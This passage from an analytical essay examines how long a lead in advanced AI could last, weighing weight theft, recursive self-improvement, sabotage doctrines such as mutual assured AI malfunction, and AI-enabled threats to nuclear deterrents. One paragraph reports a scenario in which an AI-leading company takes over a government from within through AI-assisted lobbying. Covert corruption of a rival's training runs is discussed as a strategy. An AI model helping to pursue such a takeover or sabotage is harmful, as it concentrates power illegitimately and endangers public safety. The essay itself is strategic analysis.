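The build-up times are the least certain numbers in the table. Three months for a cyber campaign allows for choosing targets, getting into their networks and winning political approval. Eighteen months for new weapons is less than half the roughly 42 months the United States took after the Trinity test to build one atomic bomb for each of its 70 targets. Superhuman AI might shorten the build-up further by designing weapons and running factories. If it cut the build-up to six months, the usable window in the middle case would be four months.

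A theft shortens the lead only if the rival can run the stolen model before it would have caught up anyway. In the middle case the theft makes no difference, because the rival has its own system by month 10 and can't use the stolen weights until month 12. In the long case, a theft after six months would cut the lead from 24 months to nine if the rival needed three months to run the model. Good security therefore matters most to a leader that is far ahead, which also has to maintain it for longest. If the chance of theft were 5 per cent each month, the leader in the long case would have about a one in three chance of getting through the first 21 months without a theft, after which a theft would no longer shorten the lead.

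A cyber lead could also end even if the rival makes no progress. Defenders can fix the flaws that the leader's system exploits, and they will search harder for them once they have seen an attack. Seven months is therefore an upper limit for the middle case, and a large campaign might use up its best methods in the first few weeks.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A long lead would require the follower to fall much further behind than it is today. The most common argument that this could happen is that AI will speed up AI research. The leader's system would help build a better one, which would help even more with the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Meanwhile, the follower would still be working with weaker tools.

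*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models recursive self-improvement as a set of feedback loops. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when the previous one rises by 1 per cent. Whether AI progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

To take an invented example, suppose an AI that is 10 per cent better raises research output by 6 per cent, and this makes the next AI another 3 per cent better. The elasticities are 0.6 and 0.5, and their product is 0.3. Each round then adds about a third as much as the one before, and the total settles at roughly

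total improvement = first improvement ÷ (1 − product)

This gives a total of 14 per cent instead of 10. If the product were 0.8, the total would be 50 per cent. At 1 or above, each round of progress would be at least as large as the last until something else limited it.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. On that evidence, the long case should not be the default. But stronger loops could lengthen a lead well before they become self-sustaining. In the example, raising the product from 0.3 to 0.8 more than triples the total gain.

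The same paper distinguishes narrow from broad capabilities. AI systems could become much better at AI research benchmarks without improving as much at other economically valuable work. A company could then pull far ahead on those benchmarks while its country gained little military or economic advantage. A lead in cyberattacks might still grow, since hacking and AI research both depend heavily on writing software.

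*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model to compare the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In this model, AI research can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. Progress can also be fast just because researchers are productive, without being self-amplifying. Growing difficulty can end a self-amplifying period. An analyst therefore can't tell from a few months of rapid progress whether a leader is about to pull away. The paper proposes measuring the causes instead, such as how much of each improvement carries over to the next system and how long each system takes to develop.

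If AI systems did most of the research, chips would matter even more than they do now. A country with ten times the compute of a rival could run roughly ten times as many AI researchers, even if both had the same models. Stealing the weights would therefore narrow the gap briefly but not close it, because the thief would still do less research afterward. This is probably the best argument that a lead could survive a theft, provided that the extra researchers do not all run into the same difficulties.

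### Why faster progress can also shorten a lead

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo explains his earlier argument that a fast-moving world would make a decisive lead more likely, and a mistake he later found in it. DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage. A "soft takeoff" is a period in which AI transforms the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster.

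He thinks that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead would probably have been enough to dominate the world. If everything moved 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years might be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common. A leader could also keep its discoveries to itself, attract the best researchers and investors, and lobby for rules that hold back competitors. Spies would have only a few years, or even months, to get secrets out of one company, whereas during the Industrial Revolution they had decades and could steal from whole economies.

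Kokotajlo's mistake was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. The two are related by

lead in months = ideas the follower lacks ÷ ideas the follower gains each month

If the leader has 60 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains ten a month, the lead is six months. If progress speeds up tenfold for everyone, the follower gains those 60 ideas in about 18 days. To stay six months ahead, the leader would need 600 ideas that the follower lacks.

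He compares the two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Likewise, the leader's advantage in time stays the same if each project relies entirely on its own ideas. If the leader gets 90 per cent of its new ideas from public research, the follower gets those ideas too, and that advantage shrinks sharply.

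The effect of acceleration therefore depends on how much of the progress is the leader's own. The leader benefits from keeping its methods unpublished and its models closed, because published methods such as DeepSeek's help everyone. Kokotajlo guesses that a company with 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. He does not derive the figure, but it roughly indicates how concentrated research might have to be.

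*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* supports this distinction. In its version with several developers, shared improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying even if no single developer is. Progress could then become extremely fast while the leader stayed only a few weeks ahead. People who expect an explosion in AI ability to produce a single winner tend to overlook that it is compatible with the short case.

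One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay suggested that leads could last longer because spying and leaks depend on people, who may not speed up as much as the technology does. Fast progress would put the leader much further ahead in the six months it might take to arrange a theft. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking. Ord's figures don't resolve this, because key atomic ideas took between two months and two years to leak, and that range runs from short enough to ruin most of the leads in the table to too long to ruin any of them.

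Ord argues that because leaks happen this fast, a developer should not build powerful AI first and leave safety work until just before the AI becomes dangerous. His advice holds in the short and middle cases, and a developer cannot know in advance that it is in the long one.

It also matters who holds the lead. According to Kokotajlo, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubts that a smaller organisation, such as a company, could. Kokotajlo replies that a company would not need to fight the United States, because it could try to take over the government from within through AI-assisted lobbying and activism. Its lead over other American developers would then matter at least as much as its lead over Chinese ones.

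### Sabotage by rivals

A follower that can't catch up in time can try to slow the leader down. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 report by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the world through AI. The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to physically attacking data centres. If every government expected this response, none would try to dominate. The report calls this condition mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which each side in the Cold War could destroy the other even if it was hit first.

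Hendrycks and Schmidt (2025) say in *A Cold War Model for AI* that the American atomic monopoly lasted only four years before the Soviets reached parity. But the Soviet test of August 1949 did not bring parity, since the Soviets still had only a handful of deliverable weapons more than two years later. The United States could therefore attack without facing much retaliation for longer than the four years they give. The online version, Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, predicts that the threat of sabotage will become normal once governments understand the danger.

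Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, criticised the proposal in a commentary for RAND. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats their main objections:

- The threat is not credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.
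- No obvious threshold tells a government when to attack, and its intelligence about the rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war.
- A state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it, so the threat might not stop anyone from racing.
- Each side would watch the other with almost paranoid intensity and could easily misread what it saw. The RAND commentary warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

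Mazarr adds that the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Peace between the nuclear powers depended on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by striking first. Under the sabotage doctrine, both sides would have to keep threatening to strike first.

The objection about intelligence has the most support from the atomic case. Five days before the Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date, even though the programme needed a reactor, a chemical plant and hundreds of tons of uranium. A data centre is easier to find than the Soviet reactor was, but its walls and power lines don't show how capable the model inside is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research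 Institute (MIRI), points out that the proposal depends on rivals being able to detect a certain level of progress and interrupt the project there, before it produces anything smarter. If AI research can become self-amplifying before it visibly speeds up, rivals might notice too late.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* answers a different objection from RAND, that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". It replies that this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one. That may be right about justice, but a state acting in self-defence would still have to know when to act and be able to stop the project.

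Mazarr's third objection is hard to reconcile with his own view of how superintelligence will arrive. He expects many small steps, spread unevenly across fields. Discoveries would need validation and factories would have to make the resulting products, so many advantages would take years to appear. If he is right, no state would suddenly become immune to attack. The objection works best against people who expect a sudden jump.

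RAND's objections are also stronger against sabotage meant to keep the peace than against sabotage meant to gain time. A government that secretly corrupts a training run does not need to hit hundreds of targets or convince anyone of a threat. In the middle case, delaying the leader by four months would cut the lead from ten months to six and the window for a cyber campaign from seven months to three. But covert sabotage can easily fail, as the British and American plan to spoil the Bitterfeld calcium did.

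As an alternative, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also gather better intelligence, keep up its own AI development, and protect its data centres and infrastructure so that no attack could cripple it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise gives priority to resilience and to countering a rival's new military capabilities, instead of winning the race. Better-protected data centres would make a lead harder to end by sabotage, but the lead would also be less useful, because a well-protected rival would be harder to coerce.

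### Nuclear deterrents

Unlike the United States in 1945, a leader in AI would start out facing rivals, China and Russia, that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. By the usable-window rule, it would have no window for imposing its will on them unless AI could first remove their ability to retaliate.

In an interview with Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describe three ways a state could undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. It could find and destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry orders to the rival's forces, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival launched.

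Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mostly on sound, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors and send unmanned vehicles to investigate. It would still have to find every submarine at the same time, because a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads.

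The need to find all of them makes success much less likely than the odds for any one submarine suggest. If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, then

chance of destroying n submarines = p^n

If the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it would have only a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying all ten, it would need a 99.5 per cent chance against each. These figures assume that the chances are independent, which they might not be, because a breakthrough in detection could reveal every submarine at once or a single decoy method could protect them all.

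Missiles on trucks are more vulnerable. States already have many satellite images, and photographs of the launchers from military parades could help train AI to recognise them. This could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. Defenders have cheap countermeasures, such as dummy launchers, netting over roads and faster trucks, which don't require AI as good as the attacker's.

AI can also help the side that is hiding. The Modern War Institute essay suggests inserting fake images into satellite feeds and using unmanned underwater vehicles as decoys that imitate missile submarines. According to the essay, any decisive lead in this contest would probably be short and hard to recognise at the time. The leading side might be unable to tell in June whether a search system that worked in March was following submarines or decoys.

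A cyber attack on the command networks may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, but digital networks connect them to the weapons, and superhuman hacking would be most useful against those networks. However, the attacker cannot test its software on the real networks without risking discovery. Even a president who was told that the system was certain to work would have to decide whether to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons based on an untested claim.

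Lalwani and Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that the main question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states can adapt. If it does, a rival could be vulnerable for a time even without an explosion in AI ability. They doubt that even very fast progress would remove every obstacle, because armed forces need time to test new systems, change their plans and rehearse an operation with thousands of steps. The table of cases has no row for disarming a nuclear power because nobody can soundly estimate this build-up time. It would have to be under three months to leave any window in the short case and under ten months in the middle one.

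How much time a rival has to adapt depends partly on what it can see. A state that filled the ocean with sensors or built a huge missile defence would give its rivals years of warning. If it only used better AI to analyse data it already collected, its rivals might not know that anything had changed and would have no reason to move their launchers more often.
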